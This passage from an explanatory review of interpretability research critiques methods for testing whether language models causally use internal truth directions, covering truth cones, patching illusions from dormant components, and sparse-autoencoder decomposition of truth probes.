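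A large effect from δ shows that the model uses some property that differs between the two classes. That property may be truth, but δ also contains the probability of the text and every other property whose average differs. Marks and Tegmark's result is better evidence for truth because they took δ from sentences about cities and used it to steer the model on sentences about translations, which share few incidental features with those about cities.

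### Directions trained to change the answer

Yu and colleagues searched for directions that change a model's answers, rather than starting from the activations of true and false statements. The search rewarded a direction when adding it made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and when removing it made the model answer "No" to true statements. It also penalised changes in the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

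They looked for up to five such directions, all perpendicular to one another. A cone is the set of all the sums of these directions in which no direction has a negative weight:

v = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with every λ at least 0

Yu and colleagues tested 64 random directions from each cone by removing them from the activations at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned all the model's truthful answers into untruthful ones, even for a five-dimensional cone. In Gemma-2-2B, it changed 100 per cent of truthful answers for cones of one and two dimensions, but 27.1 per cent for five. They conclude that models such as Qwen2.5-7B have a cone of at least five dimensions whose directions control truth judgements.

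A direction could satisfy the objective without representing truth. If it made "Yes" more likely after any statement, adding it would turn "No" into "Yes" and removing it would turn "Yes" into "No", which would meet both goals. The penalty for side effects wouldn't rule out such a direction, because the unrelated instructions were for tasks like summarising and rewriting. When the models could use any word, some answered "Sí" or "Nein". Yu and colleagues suggest that the truth representation may generalise across languages, but a general yes-or-no feature would produce the same answers.

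Yu and colleagues also compared the directions with the difference in means. In Gemma-2-9B, only the first direction in each cone had any similarity to it, with cosines between 0.12 and 0.23. The others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹, which the researchers interpret as a sign of additional structure that the difference in means misses. But random directions in a space with this many dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. Values as small as 10⁻⁹ must come from the procedure that generated the directions, so they aren't evidence of how the model represents truth.

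### Waking a dormant pathway

Another risk of searching for directions that change the output is finding one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this risk in 2023 for subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation's component along a chosen direction with the component from another prompt. Patching such a direction may change the output as if the property had moved from one prompt to the other.

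For example, suppose an activation has three components, u, r and z, and the later layers compute u + 2z. As before, u and r both carry truth, but of these two, only u affects the output. The component z is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on all ordinary text but would strongly affect the output if it were not.

| Activation | u | r | z | Output, u + 2z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
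| True statement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False statement, patched along r and z together | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patched direction is an equal mixture of r and z. The two statements differ along this direction only because they differ in r, but patching it changes both r and z. The output becomes identical to the output for the true statement, even though u, the only component the model uses for truth, still has its value for "false".

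A researcher can detect the illusion by patching the two parts of the direction separately. Patching r alone has no effect because the later layers don't use it, and patching z alone has no effect because z is 0 in both prompts. If neither part has an effect on its own, the combined effect is probably an artefact.

Difference in means avoids this particular problem, because a component that is 0 on all ordinary text has the same average for true and false statements and so doesn't appear in δ. A search for directions that change the answer can find such a component, which is another reason for caution about truth cones.

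### Splitting a truth probe into features

If a truth direction affects the output, it may do so through parts other than those that detect truth. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe was the general truth direction from the two-direction model of truth, fitted at layer 20. The researchers gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and measured how strongly it favored answering True over False.

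They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each with a direction d and a strength f. If w is the probe's direction, the probe's readout is approximately the sum of f × (w·d) over all the features. They ranked the features by the size of w·d, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in f. The top 100 on each list had only 12 features in common. The top 200 had 22 in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

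Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features near the top of both lists changed 13.0 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for features near the top of only the probe's list and 1.0 per cent for random features.

This comparison is biased towards the shared features because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. When they selected features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, using 28 features per group, the gap narrowed to 12.2 versus 8.5 per cent. But selection for effect can't explain the whole gap, since the features with the highest sensitivity changed only 5.4 per cent of answers.

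| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the readout, including strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group of features without using any information about the model's answers. They looked for a small set that could reproduce the probe's readout, which depends on each feature's strength as well as its alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing to the readout, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10 contributes 2. These features shifted the readout the most and also changed the most answers.

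The paper's title overstates its results. A feature's alignment with the probe is a poor predictor of whether it affects the answer, but the features that produce the probe's readout do affect it. Removing the whole truth direction also changed 18.1 per cent of answers.

The shared features seem to support the answer True mainly when the statement is true. In a sample of 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so at least 70 of the 86 changes must have been on true statements. If the features simply favoured the word True whatever the statement, most of the 86 changes should have been on false statements, because most of the model's original True answers were to false statements.

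These results come from one layer of one model that was instructed to deceive. The method also works only if the autoencoder captures what the probe reads. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for cheating in computer code, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's readout. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations.

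### What would justify "used"

To support the claim that a model uses its representation of truth, an intervention must change that representation and little else. Researchers can check this with separate probes for truth, text probability and the answer the model is about to give, trained on different statements from those used to find the truth direction. The intervention should also keep activations within the range they normally take. Shifts of the same size along random directions, or along a direction for text probability, should have much smaller effects.

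The choice of which output to measure matters just as much. If a researcher asks "Is this statement true?" and then "Is this statement false?", steering towards "true" should make "Yes" more likely for the first question and less likely for the second. A direction that merely favours "Yes" would make that answer more likely for both. A still better test would check whether steering also affects what the model says about the statement's consequences. If steering makes a model treat "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" as true, the model should also become more likely to say that people in Hanoi pay in Polish złoty. Neither the translation experiments nor the truth-cone experiments included such tests, and the steering experiments with the three-class probe measured only how likely the model was to complete the statement correctly.

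An intervention that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because the model may hold a second copy. Suppose two components each encode whether a statement is true, and later layers use the larger value. For a true statement, both are 1, so setting only one to 0 leaves the larger value at 1 and the output unchanged, while setting both to 0 would change the output. Later layers may also rebuild what a researcher has erased, as BERT's later layers did with part-of-speech information.

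The test may also be unable to detect an effect, as when Jayabahu steered a model that already gave rivals no truthful answers. Averages can hide effects too. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict and erased information about parts of speech, its accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 per cent on nouns. In a test made up mostly of nouns, BERT would have seemed to rely on parts of speech much less than it did.

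A null result is convincing only alongside a positive control. The same method, at the same layer and strength, should change the output when it targets a feature that the model certainly uses, such as whether a verb's subject is singular or plural.
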